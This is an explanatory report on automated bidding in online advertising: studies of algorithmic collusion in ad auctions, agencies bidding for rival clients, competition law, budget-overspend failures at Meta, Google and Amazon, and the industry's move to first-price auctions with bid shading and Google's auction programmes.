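Lower ad bids can also mean lower product prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2024) simulates two sellers on a site like Amazon, each using Q-learning to choose both a product price and a bid for the top ad slot. In the simulation, some shoppers look only at the top product, while the rest compare both.

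When every shopper compares both products, the ad slot is worthless and the programs learn to charge about 1.70, above the competitive price of 1.47. When many shoppers look only at the top product, competing sellers bid heavily for the slot and pass the cost on in their prices. The learning programs bid less, so they have less cost to pass on. They still tend to push prices up, but if enough shoppers look only at the top product, the savings on ads outweigh this and prices fall below the competitive level.

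In the extreme case where all shoppers consider only the top product, a perfect cartel would bid nothing for the slot and set its price as if ads did not exist. Competing sellers charge more than that to cover their ad costs.

The site loses advertising revenue but earns more commission from the extra sales. In the simulations, the site increased its profit by raising its commission, but not by raising the auction's reserve price.

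Zhao and Berman also examined Amazon data on more than 2,000 search terms and 2 million products. Prices were lower where shoppers searched less and sellers appeared to use more algorithms. This fits the model, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred algorithm use from how prices moved together. The data do not show that bidding programs had learned to keep ad bids low.

### Low revenue without collusion

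The main counter-evidence comes from *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, which tested three common bandit algorithms. Three bidders took part in 10 million auctions, with new random values between 0 and 1 each time and a reserve price of 0.05. Each bidder maximised its return on investment, meaning profit divided by price. All three algorithms approached the equilibrium the researchers had computed separately, including when different algorithms competed, and showed no sign of having learned to hold bids below it.

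Even so, first-price auctions brought in less revenue than second-price auctions. Suppose an impression is worth 1, and a bid of 0.25 wins 40% of the time while a bid of 0.50 wins 80% of the time. The higher bid has the better expected profit, 0.40 compared with 0.30. But the return, meaning profit divided by price, is 3 for a win at 0.25 and 1 for a win at 0.50, so the expected return is 1.2 for the lower bid and 0.8 for the higher one. A bidder that maximises return will therefore choose 0.25 without coordinating with its rivals.

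In second-price auctions, bidding the true value is still best. For first-price auctions with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the study gives a formula for the equilibrium bid *b* of a bidder with value *v*. With two bidders and a reserve price *r*, it is

*b* = *v*/(1 + ln(*v*/*r*)).

The table uses this formula and the corresponding ones for more bidders, with *r* = 0.05. The last column shows how much less revenue a first-price auction earns than a second-price auction when all bidders maximise return.

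| Bidders | Bid at value 1, maximising profit | Bid at value 1, maximising return | Revenue loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 6% |

The simulations allowed bids only in steps of 0.05. With these steps, two bidders that maximise return would both bid the reserve price in equilibrium, whatever their values. Someone who saw only the bids could easily mistake this for a perfect cartel.

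This explanation depends on what the advertiser wants. It fits a DSP whose clients compare it with others on return, but not autobidders that maximise value within a return target, because these bid their full values in first-price auctions if they use a single multiplier. However, the study reports lower first-price revenue for some related goals, including return on spend with a budget.

The researchers assumed that conditions never change and that bidders know what each impression is worth to them, and they left out budget pacing. Commercial algorithms may work differently, and outsiders can't observe their goals. The study shows that low first-price revenue is not enough to prove collusion, but the researchers state explicitly that their results are not evidence that collusion is unlikely in real ad markets.

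Its results also seem to conflict with Rawat's, since both tested bandit algorithms with changing values but Rawat found large losses. But the two studies used different algorithms and goals. Rawat's bidders also learned from about a hundredth as many auctions, so some of their low bids may have been temporary.

Whether programs collude can depend heavily on their learning rule. Q-learning programs and commercial language models have both colluded in simulated markets where sellers set prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026) proved in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that two sellers in such a market end up near the competitive price if their programs learn to avoid any action that has almost always done worse than some other action. Many standard learning methods meet this condition, but Q-learning with memory does not, because it may give up a gain now to avoid a price war later.

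Nisan and Zerah's theorem is less informative about first-price auctions because all losing bids earn zero, so few bids are always worse than another. According to *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026), no earlier proof had shown that simple programs which eventually do about as well as the best fixed bid would lead first-price auctions to the second-price outcome.

### One agency bidding for rivals

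Advertisers often hire agencies to bid for them, and two rivals may hire the same one. The agency can then lower prices deliberately, without any learning. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta analysed this in 2020, and Decarolis and colleagues later used that theory as a benchmark for learning programs.

In the auction with five advertisers, the four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. Each advertiser pays the next lower bid for each click. The table shows the equilibrium bids when all five bid independently and when advertisers 1 and 3 share an agency.

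| Advertiser | Value per click | Independent bid | Bid with shared agency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | above 3.15 | above 2.90 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.15 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agency cuts advertiser 3's bid to 1.80, which still wins the third slot at 1.60. Advertiser 2 now pays 1.80 for the second slot instead of 2.30. Because the second slot is now a better deal, advertiser 2 bids less for the top one. Advertiser 1 therefore pays 2.90 a click instead of 3.15 and saves 5 in total. Advertiser 2 also saves 5, although it isn't the agency's client. The platform's revenue falls from 96 to 86.

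Decarolis and colleagues then let one program bid for both clients and maximise their combined gain. When the program used neural networks, revenue fell in all five auctions they tested, including from 90.8 to 83.8 in this auction. When it used Q-learning, revenue fell in only three of the five, probably because a program that sets two bids has many more combinations to learn.

Decarolis and colleagues cite field evidence from a 2021 study by Decarolis and Rovigatti, which found that growing concentration among buyers had significantly reduced Google's revenue from search ads. They name coordinated bidding by agencies as one reason. A DSP that sends only its highest bid to a second-price auction can also reduce the seller's revenue, without adjusting any bids.

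### How to tell the explanations apart

One test is to raise a single bidder's bids slightly and see whether it does better by its own goal. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, raising a bid from 0.30 to 0.35 would improve both profit and return on investment. In the equilibrium between return-maximising bidders, a higher bid might increase profit but would reduce the return, so the tester has to know which goal the bidder has. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) mentions proposals for statistical audits that check for collusion using only data from a program's normal operation.

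Another option is to erase what the programs have learned and start again. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions, bids ended at quite different levels in otherwise identical runs, whereas return-maximising bidders in a stable market should return to about the same bids each time. One could also tell bidders the lowest bid that would have won. This should raise prices if a learning error is keeping them low, but should have much less effect if the bidders are already at an equilibrium.

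If an agency coordinates its clients' bids, those bids should fall when rivals join the same agency or when two agencies merge. The drop should occur mainly in auctions where both clients take part, and bids should rise again if one of them leaves the agency. The number of bidders is a less useful clue because having more bidders reduces the revenue loss both in most of the Q-learning experiments and in the return-on-investment model.

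Several causes could keep prices low in the same market. A DSP might maximise return, learn by trial and error, and bid for two rival advertisers at once. Only the DSPs and platforms can run the experiments on bidding software that would be needed to separate these causes.

### What competition law covers

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms to limit competition, so collusion that algorithms learn without an agreement is hard to prosecute. In January 2025, the economist Rawat described tacit collusion as legal in both the United States and the European Union. US law requires evidence of an agreement, and firms may otherwise set their own prices with any technology. EU law prohibits agreements, decisions by associations of firms, and "concerted practices", a term Rawat also takes to exclude tacit collusion.

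Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement is no defence. Zhao and Berman quote the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer protection agency, which said in 2024, "Price fixing by algorithm is still price fixing." Rawat cites a US case from 2015 and a British one from 2016 in which sellers on Amazon used pricing algorithms to fix prices.

Collusion is harder to prosecute when competitors use shared software. Lawyers call it "hub-and-spoke" when competitors coordinate through a common partner rather than directly. Each firm's contract with the partner may look ordinary, so prosecutors need evidence that the firms intended to limit competition. Rawat's examples include Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking site that faced charges in 2016 for capping the discounts travel agencies could offer.

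These cases involve sellers, but an ad agency that cuts one client's bid to help a rival client plays a similar role. The case against the clients would presumably be stronger if they knew about the arrangement than if they had just chosen the same agency. If two separately built bidding programs learned to keep prices low on their own, there might be no agreement or intention for a court to find.

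## What happens when spending controls fail?

In the best-documented failures, a fault in one company's software started the overspending. Other bidders seem to have made it much worse only when they ran the same faulty software. No public account shows properly working autobidders driving each other into runaway spending. But most accounts rely on advertisers' complaints and brief company statements, which rarely explain the cause.

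How much a faulty bid costs depends on the other bids. Suppose the airline, shoe shop and bank that valued a thousand impressions at $6, $4 and $3 are bidding in a second-price auction, and a fault multiplies some of their bids by ten.

| Whose bid is wrong? | Airline bids | Shoe shop bids | Bank bids | Winner | Price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Nobody's | $6 | $4 | $3 | Airline | $4 |
| The airline's | $60 | $4 | $3 | Airline | $4 |
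| The bank's | $6 | $4 | $30 | Bank | $6 |
| All three | $60 | $40 | $30 | Airline | $40 |

A fault in the airline's bid alone changes nothing, and a fault in the bank's bid alone makes the bank pay $6 for impressions worth $3. In both cases, the rivals' ordinary bids limit the price. When all three bids are wrong, the airline wins the same impressions but pays ten times as much, entirely because the other two bids are inflated. A first-price auction gives less protection against a single fault, because a bidder that mistakenly offers $60 pays $60.

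### Meta, 23 April 2023

Early on Sunday 23 April 2023, Facebook campaigns began using up their daily budgets within hours. Meta gave the start as 1 a.m. Pacific time (4 a.m. Eastern) in a status notice reprinted in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023). AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?*, a trade-press report from the next day, dated the heavy spending from about 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. Eastern. Instagram campaigns were affected much less.

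Prices rose much more than the number of ads shown. Triple Whale, a data company for online shops, found that about 2,300 US shops spent 147% more on ads than they do on a typical Sunday, Silicon Republic reported. Their clicks stayed flat, so each click cost about two and a half times as much as usual. Some ad buyers saw their CPMs nearly double, according to Digiday's *Buyers, marketers call FB glitch that spiked CPMs, cratered performance ‘Groundhog Day’*.

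Meta blamed the overspending on "a problem with an automated system" in a statement quoted in Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA's*. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta's Overspending Glitch*, published later that week, reports that Meta's sales staff told advertisers the problem came at least partly from a tool for "web-to-app" campaigns. Meta had been urging advertisers to switch on this tool, one of several that give its software more control over targeting and bids.

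Neither explanation identifies the software error. Mobile Dev Memo's *Meta’s ad spend glitch and the risks of marketing automation* suggests that an error in measuring or predicting sales made Meta's system overestimate the value of impressions. Rishabh Jain, a guest on the site's podcast, suspected budget pacing or a problem with Meta's automated shopping campaigns.

Overestimated values would inflate many bids at once, as in the last row of the table, but a pacing fault could raise prices even if every value was correct. Suppose traffic is even through the day and all the ad slots normally sell. If every advertiser tried to spend a full day's budget in two hours, the average price would have to rise twelvefold for all the money to be spent. Brandon Biancalani of the agency Modifly described a similar case to Digiday. Much of the spending in the agency's accounts fell within an hour or two,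 and Biancalani thought CPMs rose because the same thing was happening to everyone.

Under either explanation, competition between faulty campaigns probably caused much of the price rise. One company's software was placing all the bids, so a single fault could inflate thousands of them without any campaign reacting to another. Yarden Shaked, chief executive of the data company Varos, called it a "bidding war for nothing", according to MediaPost, but there is no public evidence that campaigns raised their bids in response to each other, as rivals in a bidding war usually do. Pacing software that still worked would have tended to lower its bids as prices rose. Software that aimed for a target return would have reacted more slowly, because sales data can take days to arrive.

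Advertisers paused campaigns by hand, and Meta temporarily stopped showing ads on Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. Meta marked the problem as resolved at 7:40 p.m. Eastern, according to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*. Meanwhile, some larger brands started new campaigns to take advantage of the reduced competition.

### Why the daily budgets were so high

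A cost cap is an advertiser's limit on the cost of a result such as a sale. An advertiser that relies on one often sets a daily budget far above what it intends to spend. AdExchanger gives the example of a film star praising a bedding company's pillowcases on television. The company could briefly sell far more than usual at a good price, but a normal budget would stop its ads just when they were most profitable.

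On ordinary days, a cost cap keeps spending low because few sales can be won at or below the capped advertising cost. With a cap of $20.80 per sale, for example, an advertiser would have to make about 2,400 sales to spend $50,000 in a day. Advertisers can therefore set a daily budget 10 to 20 times what they would plan to spend even on a busy day, but a budget that high gives little protection if the cap fails.

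One account had a $50,000 daily budget and usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday. By 9 a.m. on 23 April it had spent $60,000, with no recorded sales or site traffic. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error*, from about two weeks after the failure, describes a woman who sells homemade clothes. She had a $10,000 budget but usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday, and Meta charged her $12,500. AdExchanger argues that it would hardly have mattered if the budgets had failed but the cost caps had worked, because advertisers would still have paid an acceptable price for each sale.

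Sources disagree about whether the caps failed. MediaPost reported that companies with cost caps were not affected. AdExchanger reported repeatedly that the caps had stopped working, and these two ad accounts probably could not have spent so much for nothing if their caps had held. Both reports could be partly right if the caps failed only in campaigns that used the web-to-app tool.

The caps could also have failed without any fault in the capping software. Suppose an advertiser sets a cap of $20 per sale, and the model predicts a 0.1% chance that an impression will lead to a sale. The autobidder can pay up to 2 cents for that impression, or a $20 CPM. If a fault raises the prediction to 1%, the autobidder can pay up to a $200 CPM and still appear to stay within the cap until the data show that the predicted sales did not happen. This would fit Mobile Dev Memo's theory, but Meta has not confirmed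 it.

Meta and its advertisers also disagreed about the daily limit. In Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*, a Meta spokesperson said the company had no evidence of spending that exceeded daily budgets by more than the 25% its rules then allowed. AdExchanger's first report described campaigns spending more than double their daily caps, and Search Engine Land described accounts spending up to four times their daily budgets.

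The two accounts with published figures support Meta, since one spent 120% of its budget and the other exactly 125%. Some of the higher figures may compare actual spending with what advertisers intended to spend, but the limit may still have failed for some campaigns. Even if it held everywhere, it didn't prevent the clothes seller from paying at least 80 times her usual Sunday amount. Under the 75% allowance Meta has since introduced, the same failure could have cost her $17,500.

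Meta did not alert every affected account. Advertisers had to discover the loss themselves and file a claim showing weeks of normal spending and results for comparison. Meta rejected the clothes seller's first claim within days. Six agency executives said Meta had told them to expect refunds of about half to two-thirds of that day's spending, probably as advertising credits.

Meta began paying refunds on 12 May, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*, which cites Bloomberg. The amounts were inconsistent, and many small advertisers were still waiting. Meta agreed to refund all accounts without individual claims after three weeks of pressure from large advertisers, according to a later opinion column, AdExchanger's *There’s A Lot Wrong With Google’s And Meta’s Non-Transparent ‘Refund’ Practices*.

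### Google's yellow ads, 4 December 2018

A Google training exercise is a clearer example of a fault in a single bidder. On 4 December 2018, a trainee learning Google's buying system placed a live order by mistake, according to BBC's *Google trainee puts up dummy advert by mistake*. For about 45 minutes, blank yellow rectangles appeared on websites and apps in the United States and Australia.

AdExchanger's *Multimillion-Dollar Oops!* traced the order to an account belonging to The Iconic, an Australian fashion retailer that Google said was not responsible. The order went through Google's DSP, Display & Video 360, and reached publishers through Google's exchange and another exchange, Rubicon Project. CPMs were above $20. AdExchanger confirmed at least $1.6 million of spending, or about $36,000 a minute, and its sources thought the total might exceed $10 million. Mediavine, which manages ads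 for publishers, saw hourly spending rise by 840%.

There is no sign that rivals joined in; they lost auctions and so did not spend the money they had bid. Google said the mistake did not affect other advertisers, but AdExchanger reported that the yellow ads pushed other buyers out. Those buyers' pacing software may have raised bids later in the evening to make up for the missed spending.

It is less clear why the yellow ads cost so much. Google's exchange used second-price rules until 2019, so even a very high bid there should have won at roughly the next bidder's price, unless a floor or a second bid from the same campaign pushed the price up. The published figures do not separate prices by exchange, so they are not enough to explain the cost.

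Google stopped the campaign after discovering the mistake and promised to pay the publishers in full. Some publishers had feared losing the money, because exchanges can take back payments for invalid traffic. Instead, they made an unexpected profit at Google's expense.

### When software receives the wrong number

Some losses begin when one system sends bad data to another, even though the auction works normally. On the night of 27 March 2022, Facebook began sending minimum budgets to outside software in an inconsistent format, according to ToneDen's *Facebook Overspend Bug Refund Instructions*. ToneDen's software, which managed Facebook campaigns for clients, used these figures to reset budgets, making them about 100 times too high.

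That number suggests a mix-up between dollars and cents. A $5 minimum sent as 500 cents becomes $500 if the receiving program reads the number as dollars. Facebook's pacing software then had a much larger budget to spend, and affected campaigns quickly used up their total budgets before ToneDen's system paused them. Those totals still limited each loss, and ToneDen's account gives no reason to think that competitors added to the losses. The company asked Facebook for refunds and told its clients to file their own claims.

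In November 2022, an Amazon fault misreported how much advertisers had spent, according to Value Added Resource's *Amazon's Holiday Ad Glitch Costs Add Up*. The fault also made ads look more successful than they were, so some advertisers spent more. MediaPost gave estimates of the cost to advertisers ranging from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. If many advertisers raised their bids because of the same false figures, they would have driven up each other's prices, but no published data show whether this happened.

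Amazon later gave some advertisers credits. Ryan Walker of the agency Momentum Commerce said that 20 of its clients received them, but some got too much and others too little.

### Later failures at Meta

Meta's ad system failed again on 14 February 2024. The marketing agency 1-800-D2C found that two clients' campaigns had spent about 75% of their daily budgets in under a couple of hours, according to The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024). CPMs had risen from under $28 to about $250, and the ads had produced almost no revenue.

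Meta admitted to a bug that day but did not tell the agency what had gone wrong. If rivals' normal bids set the price, one campaign's inflated bid would probably not explain a ninefold price rise. The rise is more consistent with a fault shared by many campaigns, or an error in the prices Meta charged.

Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by ‘thousands’* reported what appears to be the same failure. Barry Hott, a marketing consultant, said that campaigns seemed to ignore their cost caps. Meta restored service and apologised, but it did not guarantee refunds. One advertiser who had lost $6,000 received a credit of about $80, though the claim was still open. Meta refunded the agency 1-800-D2C almost a month later. The agency said the tool kept overspending and ignoring cost caps, and it stopped using the tool in early April.

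Other advertisers described sudden bursts of spending that year. In Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024), Ashvin Melwani of the supplement brand Obvi said that a campaign that had been spending about $280 an hour spent $6,000 in one hour. Meta denied that bugs had become more common and said it had reduced the number of disruptions since the previous year. Its status site had listed at least a dozen disruptions since late May, four of them major.

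In November 2025, advertisers again reported campaigns spending their whole daily budget, or sometimes 150% of it, in the first hour of the day. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025) draws on interviews with ten advertisers. Some also said that campaigns meant to produce sales, which normally had CPMs of $30 to $60, were buying poor traffic at around $10.

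At $10, a given sum buys three to six times as many impressions as usual, so this problem looks like a fault in choosing impressions rather than a price war. It may not have affected the same campaigns as the bursts of spending. Meta said it had fixed a few technical bugs and saw no further worrying trends, but six advertisers later reported major new problems.

### Faults at Google and Amazon

In November 2021, Google had a bidding failure similar to Meta's. For nine hours, a fault in its autobidder for shopping ads increased impressions and spending. Google fixed the fault and, two weeks later, began issuing credits, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Issued Credits For Shopping Ads CPC Bug*.

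Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shopping Ads Bug Causes CPCs To Skyrocket* quotes an advertiser in France who spent €800 the day before the fault, at €0.35 a click. On the day of the fault, the average price rose to €0.75, and the account had spent more than €900 by 4 p.m. That bought about 1,200 clicks, down from about 2,300 the day before. Higher bids across many campaigns would explain the price increase, but Google did not say how much each advertiser's own bids contributed.

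In May 2022, Google said that a technical fault had "incorrectly inflated" click prices in some campaigns outside the United States. Some advertisers reported increases of more than 300%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads CPC Bug Inflates Click Prices By 300%+* (2022). Competition would matter only if the fault made bids too high, but Google's wording could also describe a mistake in calculating the charge after a normal auction.

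A DSP can also overcharge without visibly disturbing the auction. Early in 2024, Google told some Display & Video 360 customers that it had overcharged them for "a subset of impressions" between July and December 2023. AdExchanger reported in *How Facebook Profits From Overspending Errors; And, Speaking Of … (Hi, Google)* that five buyers it spoke to had asked which impressions these were, and none had got a clear answer.

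Failures can also keep campaigns from spending. In May 2025, Google campaigns aimed only at new customers stopped spending their budgets, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Spending Bug With New Customer Acquisition Since May 15* (2025). Those advertisers lost potential sales, while their rivals faced less competition and may have paid less for ads.

Amazon seller Prue Millsap reported in September 2025 that her account had spent almost $300,000 on ads outside Amazon that she could not stop. According to the agency blog My Amazon Guy, Amazon staff found a technical error specific to her account on 2 October. If the error was confined to her account, it was not a shared bidding fault.

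### Who bears the loss

On a closed platform such as Meta's, an advertiser's overspending becomes the platform's revenue, so the platform can refund it by giving up money it would not otherwise have earned. On the open web, much of the money goes to publishers, who have supplied real ad space in return. A refund must then come either from the publishers or from the buying company's own funds, as it did with Google in 2018.

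Google and Meta have often compensated advertisers with credits for more ads. AdExchanger's columnist argues these are not real refunds, because a business can't use them to pay wages or rent. The clothes seller had to borrow money while she waited. Advertisers may get nothing if the platform considers the ads valid. In November 2025, several advertisers said this made refunds almost impossible to get, even though the ads had produced few sales.

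Search Engine Roundtable's *Bait & Switch* (2026) describes two cases in which Google cancelled promotional credits after an advertiser had spent them, leaving the client over budget.

Meta's new terms make advertisers solely responsible for changes its AI makes to their ads, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026). The terms cover the content of ads and do not settle who pays when a bidding system fails.

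### Missing evidence

A platform could measure how much competition added to a loss by replaying the auctions from its records. In the example with three inflated bids, it would keep the airline's bid at $60 but correct the other two. The price would fall from $40 to $4, so the rivals' faulty bids account for $36 of the original price. A real replay would also have to rerun the pacing software, because each bid depends on what the campaign has already spent. Meta and Google have not published such an analysis for any of these failures.

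Refunds raise a similar problem, because the platform needs to estimate what an advertiser would have spent and sold on a normal day. Mobile Dev Memo doubted that Meta could do this for every account. Comparing sales with the previous day or week can mislead, especially after a promotion, and many companies had run promotions for Earth Day on 22 April 2023, the day before Meta's failure.

The total losses are also uncertain. AdExchanger first reported estimates of tens of millions of dollars for the April 2023 failure and later said the total was likely in the hundreds of millions, but it did not publish a calculation. The shops in Triple Whale's sample spent about $2.2 million more than usual. Meta has millions of advertisers, so a far higher total is possible, but the sampled shops may not be typical.

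The published cases can't show how often spending controls fail, or whether independent bidding systems fail less often than those run by platforms, because some failures are more likely to be reported than others. Advertisers who lost money had good reason to complain publicly, while those who gained from a rival's failure did not. The press also hears more about Meta and Google, whose faults can affect thousands of customers at once, than about a smaller DSP that can settle privately with a few clients.

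## What happens when buyers and sellers change their algorithms?

When one side of the ad market changes its software, the other side usually adapts, but this can take weeks or months, and prices can change a lot in the meantime. Companies made most of the changes described here deliberately, unlike the accidental failures of spending controls, and their software then carried out those decisions in billions of auctions.

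### Why exchanges moved to first-price auctions

The move began with a dispute over who could bid first. Google owned both the leading ad server for publishers, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. Under a rule called First Look, AdX could buy each impression in DFP before other exchanges could bid, according to Judge Brinkema's April 2025 opinion, published by FindLaw. An AdX bid of $1.07 CPM that met the publisher's floor won even when other exchanges were offering $1.08 and $1.10. AdX could also bid in real time, while the other exchanges had to set their prices in advance.

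Publishers responded with header bidding, in which code at the top of their pages collected live bids from several exchanges before DFP ran its own auction. The best of these bids often became the floor that AdX had to beat. Many large publishers adopted header bidding in 2015, and it increased their revenue substantially.

Header bidding works badly when each exchange runs a second-price auction. Suppose the airline bids $6 on one exchange, where the next bid is $2. On another exchange, the shoe shop bids $4 and the bank bids $3. Each exchange sends its second price to the publisher, so the first sends $2 and the second sends $3. The shoe shop wins and the publisher receives $3, although the airline was willing to pay $6. If both exchanges sent their highest bids instead, the airline would win.

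*Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) lists this problem among the reasons for the switch in 2018 and 2019, along with demands for more transparency and sellers' concerns about revenue.

### How long did bidders take to adjust?

After the switch, DSPs began to offer bid shading, which AdExchanger's *Beeswax Gets Into Bid Shading With An Eye On Data Sharing* describes as one of the most popular ways to avoid overpaying.

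The right amount of shading changes as rivals learn to shade too. In the earlier example, the airline did best by bidding $4.50 for an impression worth $6. Suppose its rivals now lower their bids, so that $4.50 wins 85% of the time instead of 70%, and $4 wins 75% instead of 50%. The expected gain is now $1.28 from bidding $4.50 and $1.50 from bidding $4, so the airline should lower its bid as well. That gives its rivals a reason to lower their bids again, so prices can keep falling for some time after the rules change.

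*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke et al., 2021) measured how bidders responded when publishers switched auction formats at different times. In the January 2022 version, the price of a sold impression jumped by 35% to 75% compared with publishers that had not switched. After the later switches, prices generally returned to their old level within about 60 days. The study excludes publishers that used header bidding, and a second estimation method gave weaker results in a 2026 revision.

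Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, found a similar pattern on another platform, which changed its auction rules in early 2019. They compared a large US website with sites in countries where the platform had not yet made the change. Prices and revenue rose at first but returned to their previous levels after about five weeks. The increase in revenue was statistically significant only in the second and third weeks.

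They then looked at individual bids, using ads that the same bidder had tried to show in the same place before and after the switch. These bids fell by only about 5% on average. To judge whether that was enough, Alcobendas and Zeithammer worked out what an impression would have to be worth for each bid to make sense. If a bidder with value *v* prefers a bid *b* to a lower bid *c*, its expected gain from *b* must be at least as large:

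(*v* − *b*) × *P*(*b*) ≥ (*v* − *c*) × *P*(*c*),

where *P* is the probability of winning. Rearranging gives the lowest value that could justify the bid:

*v* ≥ (*b* × *P*(*b*) − *c* × *P*(*c*)) / (*P*(*b*) − *P*(*c*)).

Suppose an advertiser bid $5 under second-price rules, where its best bid is what the impression is worth to it. Under first-price rules, it now bids $4.75 and wins 75% of the time, though a bid of $4 would win 50% of the time. The formula gives a value of at least $6.25, so the advertiser is bidding as if the impression had become at least 25% more valuable. The impression is really still worth $5, so the advertiser would gain an average of 50 cents by bidding $4 but only 19 cents by bidding $4.75.

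For the average ad in the study, bidders acted as if the value had risen by at least 30%. Three months after the switch, bids were still too high for about three-quarters of the ads, with no sign of improvement.

This makes it harder to explain why overall prices returned to normal so quickly. Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that the same bidders may have shaded their bids properly on new ads, or that other bidders adjusted more. They studied only long-running ads with many bids, and could not rule out that bidders were neglecting those ads.

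The bidders' goals may also be part of the explanation. The test assumes that bidders maximise profit, but many autobidders are designed to win as much value as a return target allows. Such a bidder has less reason to shade its bids, so it could fail the test even when it is working as intended.

The slow adjustment makes short experiments misleading for sellers. An exchange that tried first-price rules for three weeks would have seen higher revenue and might have expected it to last. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* cites reports of significant revenue losses at some exchanges after the switch. Lower revenue under first-price rules does not necessarily mean that bidders are colluding.

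### Floors that learn from past bids

Sellers can use bids from earlier auctions to set their floors. If the seller in a second-price auction sees that the airline regularly bids $6 while its highest rival bids $4, the seller can raise the price from $4 by setting the floor at, say, $5.40.

The airline then has a reason to hide what it is willing to pay. Suppose the seller sets each day's floor at 90% of the airline's bid from the day before. If the airline keeps bidding its full value of $6, it pays $5.40 and gains $0.60 per thousand impressions. If it cuts its bid to $4.50, it loses the first day's auctions because the floor is still $5.40. From the second day, the floor is $4.05 and the airline gains $1.95, more than three times as much as before. The seller now earns less than it did when the airline bid $6.

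When the seller learns from past bids, today's bid affects tomorrow's price, so a second-price auction no longer rewards honest bidding.

First-price auctions have a similar problem. Software that looks at each auction separately will meet any floor below the impression's value, because a small gain is better than none. The seller can therefore raise the floor gradually until the airline pays almost $6. A more patient bidder would refuse some profitable impressions so that the seller learns to keep the floor low.

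One remedy is to set each buyer's floor using only other buyers' bids, so the airline can't lower its own floor by bidding less. But this works poorly when one DSP places most of the bids, since there is little other data to learn from. It also fails if the airline and its rivals all use a DSP that lowers their bids together.

Goke and colleagues describe buyers' distrust of floors that changed from auction to auction as part of the background to the switch to first-price auctions. Sellers still used floors after the switch, and *Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (2023) studies how to set them on Yahoo's sites.

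### Google's auction programmes

Google responded to header bidding by changing its own auctions in several ways. The court found that some of these changes were anticompetitive, partly because Google controlled the publisher's ad server as well as the exchange.

With Last Look, AdX could see the winning header bid before making its own offer. In an example from the court's opinion, an AdX advertiser was willing to pay $1.50 and the best header bid was $1.00. The publisher would have received $1.50 in a fair first-price auction, but with Last Look, AdX could win by offering $1.01.

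Google then made AdX's fee depend on the competition, a system it called dynamic revenue share. AdX usually kept about 20% of what the advertiser paid. If an advertiser offered $1.20, the publisher would receive $0.96, and a header bid of $1.00 would win. By cutting its fee to 15%, AdX could raise the publisher's share to $1.02 and win. It charged 25% or more on impressions with less competition, which kept the average fee at about 20%. Rival exchanges could not do this as effectively because they did not know what AdX would offer.

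Project Poirot, which began in 2017, lowered the bids that Display & Video 360, Google's DSP, sent to exchanges other than AdX. The first version led the DSP's advertisers to spend 9% more on AdX and 10% less elsewhere. After a second version launched in late 2018, some bids on other exchanges were as much as 90% lower. AdX's main competitors lost an average of 15% of their revenue from the DSP.

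Despite these effects, Brinkema did not count Poirot as part of Google's unlawful conduct, partly because the DSP was outside the markets at issue in the case. She also thought Poirot appeared to be a reasonable way to protect advertisers from exchanges running unfair auctions.

A buyer can test whether an exchange runs a genuine second-price auction by lowering its bids at random. In such an auction, a lower bid may lose, but if it still wins, the price stays the same. Suppose the airline bids $6 and pays $5.50, then bids $5 and pays $4.60. A single result like this could reflect weaker competition in the second auction. But if the price falls with the airline's bid across thousands of random trials, the exchange is probably not charging a true second price, and the airline should shade its bids.

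Google ended Last Look in 2019 but at the same time introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which prohibited publishers from setting a higher floor for AdX than for other exchanges. Some publishers had used higher floors to screen out poor ads or to reduce their dependence on Google, even if that cost them some revenue. The rules increased AdX's sales and reduced those of its rivals. Brinkema found that Last Look, the earlier First Look, dynamic revenue share and Unified Pricing Rules had helped Google entrench its monopoly power.

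Critics of Google also complain about two programmes that do not appear in the court's account of its conduct, Bernanke and reserve price optimisation. They say Bernanke used past auction data to adjust bids from Google's smaller advertisers, and reserve price optimisation set price floors for individual buyers on AdX. OpenX (2025), a rival exchange that is suing Google, complains that Poirot did not shade bids on AdX even though AdX used reserve price optimisation. If that is true, it weakens the argument that Poirot simply protected advertisers, since they had reason to shade their bids on AdX too.

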